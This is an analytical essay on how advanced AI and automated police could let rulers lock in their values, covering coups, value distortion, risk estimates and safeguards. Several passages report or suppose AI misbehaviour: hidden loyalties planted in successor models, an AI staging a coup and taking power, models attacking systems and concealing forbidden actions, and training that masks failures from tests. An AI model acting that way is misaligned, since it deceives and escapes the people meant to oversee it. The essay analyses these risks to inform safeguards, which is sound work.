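New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Police can confiscate a banned device, but the rulers have to recognise the danger before they can ban it. Finnveden and colleagues think inventions would matter less if one group were so far ahead that no new device could help a weak rival overtake it.

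Automation would make the most difference to rebellion, because many revolts succeeded only after the security forces joined them or stood aside.

### Leipzig and the need for obedient people

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched around the centre of Leipzig, in East Germany. Erich Honecker, the party leader, had told local officials to prevent such demonstrations, and thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, though some militiamen had failed to turn up. The conductor Kurt Masur, three local party secretaries and two others appealed publicly for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, phoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and told the police to act only in self-defence.

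Automated police would have replaced the militiamen who stayed at home and any officers who might have refused to shoot. Whether they would have stopped the march depends on who could command them. Hackenberg could still have hesitated as he did if they needed his order, but his doubts would not have mattered if Honecker could have commanded them directly.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and power is spread through society because any of these people may refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Strikes would then lose much of their force, and the ruler could eventually discard even the allies who helped him take power.

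A crackdown is more likely to be carried out if it depends on fewer people. Suppose it needs ten commanders, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All ten will obey only about one time in nine. If machines replace eight of them, the remaining two will both obey nearly two times in three. Real commanders influence one another, so the true odds would differ, but replacing some with machines would still leave fewer people who might refuse.

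Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as military planning and can run robots that replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but this estimate doesn't show that a robot can control a crowd.

They also expect loyalty to a leader to enter such systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which should win if the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In another scenario, the head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which the army later buys.

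### Preserved values, loyal workers and suppressed rivals

The argument for very long lock-in goes well beyond policing. Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution built on AGI could do three things:

1. Preserve a detailed record of its founders' values without losing any of it.
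2. Staff itself with AI workers that keep pursuing those values.
3. Prevent anyone else from becoming strong enough to stop it.

Storing the values is the easiest part of locking them in. Writing preserves only a few of an author's opinions, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that arose after their deaths. A stored AI that had discussed thousands of cases with the founders could answer such questions. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If an institution keeps nine copies of a rule, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that most of them are corrupted is about 1 in 1,100, and it falls quickly as copies are added.

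Keeping the AI workers loyal is harder, because it requires solving the alignment problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved it, but they expect that AI could eventually be more dependable than human staff. Its makers could build it without a desire for status, test it in thousands of simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts.

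Even a loyal AI might change its values as it learned. The institution could restart an original copy for important decisions, or ask many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote. But voting wouldn't protect the founders' values if some new fact led every copy to doubt the founders. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AI away from such facts, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technological progress. That would block every kind of moral discovery, including lawful kinds that could continue even if the law were fully enforced against citizens.

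To suppress rivals, the institution must start with unchallenged military and economic power, which is the strongest assumption in the argument. It would then need only enough surveillance to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a competing power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's major powers agreed to set up such an institution, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They regard the steps on storage and defence as solid and the step on loyalty as less certain.

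This is mostly a claim about what would be feasible, and feasible things often do not happen. Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons why people might try. Leaders would not have to aim for permanent control at the outset. They could secure their rule for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for a few centuries. And if society had a fixed chance of entering a permanent state each year, even a small one would add up. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 63 per cent over a thousand years. However, the calculation applies equally to good permanent states, and nobody knows whether the annual chance is anywhere near that high.

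The philosopher William MacAskill defends a weaker claim in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that the effects of present choices may not fade over the centuries, as many people assume they will unless they cause human extinction. His reasons are AI-run institutions, much longer lives and the ability to design the values of new beings. On this view, early choices can matter even if nobody achieves complete control. A government that lasted only 50 years might still affect the distant future if it trained the AI systems that its successors kept using.

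### How rulers' values become distorted

Lock-in would do less harm if the preserved values were wise. But there are several reasons to expect powerful people's values to be worse than those they would hold if well informed, or those the governed would accept in free discussion.

Flattery leaves rulers with false beliefs. The Soviet census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, far fewer than Stalin expected, partly because millions had died in a famine that his policies had caused. The government suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians, which gave whoever ran the next census a strong reason to report a larger population. A ruler who hears only good news may sincerely value a policy that he would abandon if he knew its effects.

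When people fake loyalty, they hide what the public thinks. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn from their praise. If he mistakes the praise for agreement, he will believe that his values would survive a free discussion and see no reason to hold one.

Selection affects who becomes a ruler. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek argued that people with scruples do badly in a totalitarian party because the party promotes those willing to do its cruel work. In Caplan's account of the Soviet collapse, selection also operates between regimes, because those with ruthless leaders outlast those whose leaders hesitate. Selection is far from perfect, since Gorbachev rose through the same party as more ruthless Soviet leaders.

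Status contests can distort values without deliberate deception. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *Morality is Scary* (2021) that few people work out their morals through careful reflection. He draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game* to describe people competing at whatever their group counts as virtue. During China's Cultural Revolution, people showed their devotion with ever larger and more elaborate Mao badges. The badges used so much aluminium that Mao reportedly asked for the metal back to build aircraft. Wei Dai worries that AI that faithfully served such values would carry the contest much further.

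These distortions could enter an automated police system in three places. The most obvious is its rules. Meritown's officials, for example, penalised petitions against local government.

The thresholds for suspicion are less visible. A ruler who sees plots everywhere will want a low threshold, which will mostly catch innocent people. If the police then extract confessions from them, the ruler will take the confessions as proof of the plots.

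The AI's training may matter most over a long period, because it affects cases that no rule covers. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained language models on documents discussing how the models should behave, before the usual training on examples. Two models later trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which documents had been used. The researchers used this method to reduce misbehaviour, but a ruling group could presumably write its own documents. Officials who wanted to please the leader would have a strong incentive to make these more zealous than he had asked.

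With no human police to quietly ignore a foolish rule, the leader would have to notice such mistakes himself.

### Quarrels within the elite

A ruling group seldom agrees on everything, and its members are often more dangerous to a dictator than the public is. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Using cameras to watch the public therefore guards against the smaller threat. But the new leader after a palace coup may share the old one's values, so these figures don't measure how often the values of those in power change.

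Police robots programmed to be loyal would need a rule specifying whom to obey. In August 1991, the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB, the security service, joined a coup against Gorbachev and confined him to his holiday home. The vice-president declared himself acting president. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, denounced the coup from the parliament building in Moscow. KGB commandos declined to storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. An instruction to robots to obey "the president" could have meant Gorbachev, the vice-president or Yeltsin. If the plotters had held the passwords, the robots might have stormed the building.

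A ruler could avoid this problem by keeping all the passwords himself. His colleagues would have good reason to stop him, since they would be at his mercy if he succeeded. Davidson and colleagues find this hopeful, because even powerful people who don't know who would end up in control have an interest in preventing anyone from gaining that control.

### Rival states

Finnveden and colleagues can ignore foreign pressure only because they assume a world government or something close to it. No country is near that position, and many would resist a country that was. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives this expected resistance as one reason to think the risk is low.

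Althaus, who has studied the danger from malevolent leaders, doubts that other countries would resist so effectively. North Korea supports his view, since the Kim family has ruled there since 1948 even though the country's neighbours are richer and most of the world dislikes its government. A regime can control its own people without conquering anyone, and it can buy or copy AI invented elsewhere. The profile includes this possibility, in which one large country remains under such a regime indefinitely while the rest of the world stays free.

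Rivalry also has drawbacks, because countries may need to cooperate to control pandemics or dangerous AI. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government to deal with such catastrophes could help bring about a worse one. If he is right, the institutions that reduce some risks to humanity would make permanent tyranny easier.

### AI that is not reliably loyal

Rulers control human officers with threats and appeals to loyalty. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that neither works on autonomous AI, which cannot be imprisoned and can only imitate devotion to a party or nation. Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, calls such systems "a-legal" because he thinks their conduct can't be classed as legal or illegal. He expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because it can move across borders and act unpredictably,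 and because it will put many citizens out of work in countries whose governments depend on growth for their popularity.

The point about punishment is weaker than it seems, because a ruler who can test, retrain or delete a machine doesn't need it to be afraid or loyal. Veitch's argument therefore depends on his further claim that advanced AI will escape such control, and he gives little support for that claim.

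AI developers provide better evidence. Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch such behaviour, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

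A government could rehearse ordinary arrests with automated police as often as it liked, but its survival would depend on how they behaved in a mass uprising or a split in the leadership, which would be rare and unfamiliar. Training them for a particular test may not help. Anthropic's researchers found that one such method reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

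The same researchers also found methods that worked better. Models improved in situations very unlike their training when they were trained to explain why some actions were better than others, or on documents about the principles they should follow. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved scores on the relevant tests for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on. Better scores on chosen tests may again hide problems elsewhere. But unreliable AI looks like a temporary obstacle to lock-in, and research that helps well-meaning developers make AI reliable could also help dictators.

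Unreliable AI would not necessarily free people either. If developers keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI systems with their own goals may end up in charge. The rulers' values would not last, but the public would be no better off. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which an AI carries out a coup that succeeds for a while, then takes power for itself.

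### Published estimates of the risk

Very few people have put numbers on permanent tyranny, and their numbers describe different events.

| Source | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if the number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan, 2008 | The same, if only one country remains | 25% |
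| 80,000 Hours, 2024, since revised | Someone uses new technology to entrench their rule, over roughly the next century | 0.3% |

Caplan's estimate depends almost entirely on whether the world unites under one government. If the only two possibilities were a single world state and no fall in the number of countries, his overall figure of 5 per cent would imply about a one in five chance of a single world state. He called his estimate guesswork, and made it long before modern language models existed.

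80,000 Hours estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism by multiplying three guesses: a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone then tries, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. The result is about 0.3 per cent. 80,000 Hours ranked the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because the path to this outcome involves "multiple unlikely steps". The last guess matters most, since someone who gave an attempt a 50 per cent chance of success would get about 3 per cent overall.

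80,000 Hours seems to have raised its own estimate about ninety-fold. Althaus quoted the profile as giving about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely, whereas the current version gives about 1 in 330. A revision that large is a good reason not to rely on either number. 80,000 Hours also now takes a broader version of the problem more seriously. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) covers any small group that uses AI to gain enormous power, and 80,000 Hours ranks this among the world's most pressing issues.

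None of these figures measures the chance of a milder outcome, such as a government using automated police to keep one country's bad laws in place for an extra 80 years. This outcome would need fewer unlikely steps, because it doesn't require world domination or machines that keep working after their makers are gone.

### Safeguards and the value of some stability

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people may want to make basic human rights very hard to remove, and that some stability may be needed to stop a worse group from locking in its values first. They favour institutions that resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Germany's 1949 constitution works a little like this. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but leaves voters free to change almost everything else. The safeguards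 below similarly try to protect the means of changing the rules.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let independent groups test whether it does. This would restore some of the protection that the Leipzig marchers gained when militiamen stayed at home. It would be most useful against a sudden seizure of power, which is usually illegal, and less useful against a government that changes the law first. Veitch quotes Hayek's warning that the law can "legalise what to all intents and purposes remains arbitrary action". Somebody also has to decide what counts as unlawful, and if the head of state appoints that person, the AI may refuse very little. Outsiders would also need to check for hidden loyalties, since a model that refuses illegal orders in every test might still secretly obey one person.

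**Divided control.** Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that extreme actions should need authorisation from several independent people. This would restore some of the check that human commanders provide and automation removes. Each person's share of the forces must be small, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks. The forces must also be independent of each other, because three suppliers that trained their robots on the same official documents might produce three forces with the same loyalties.

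A leader on the way to absolute power could try to remove both safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as a supplier's technical limits on its own systems, and that a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never try. This reply is more convincing for a democracy with working courts than for a country whose ruler already controls the suppliers.

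A surveillance law that expires unless the legislature renews it makes its supporters defend it again every few years. The American record is mixed. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set some of its powers to expire at the end of 2005, including the one that the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress had to vote each time that power was due to expire, but it kept granting extensions, and many lawmakers learned of the bulk collection only when Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let the expanded power lapse in 2020.

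Expiry dates on police powers guard against lock-in better than most safeguards because the powers end unless the legislature renews them. They work only while the legislature can refuse renewal, so they must be in place before a ruling group controls it. They also need to cover the cameras, records and trained software, because a later government could quickly start using any that survived after the legal power lapsed.
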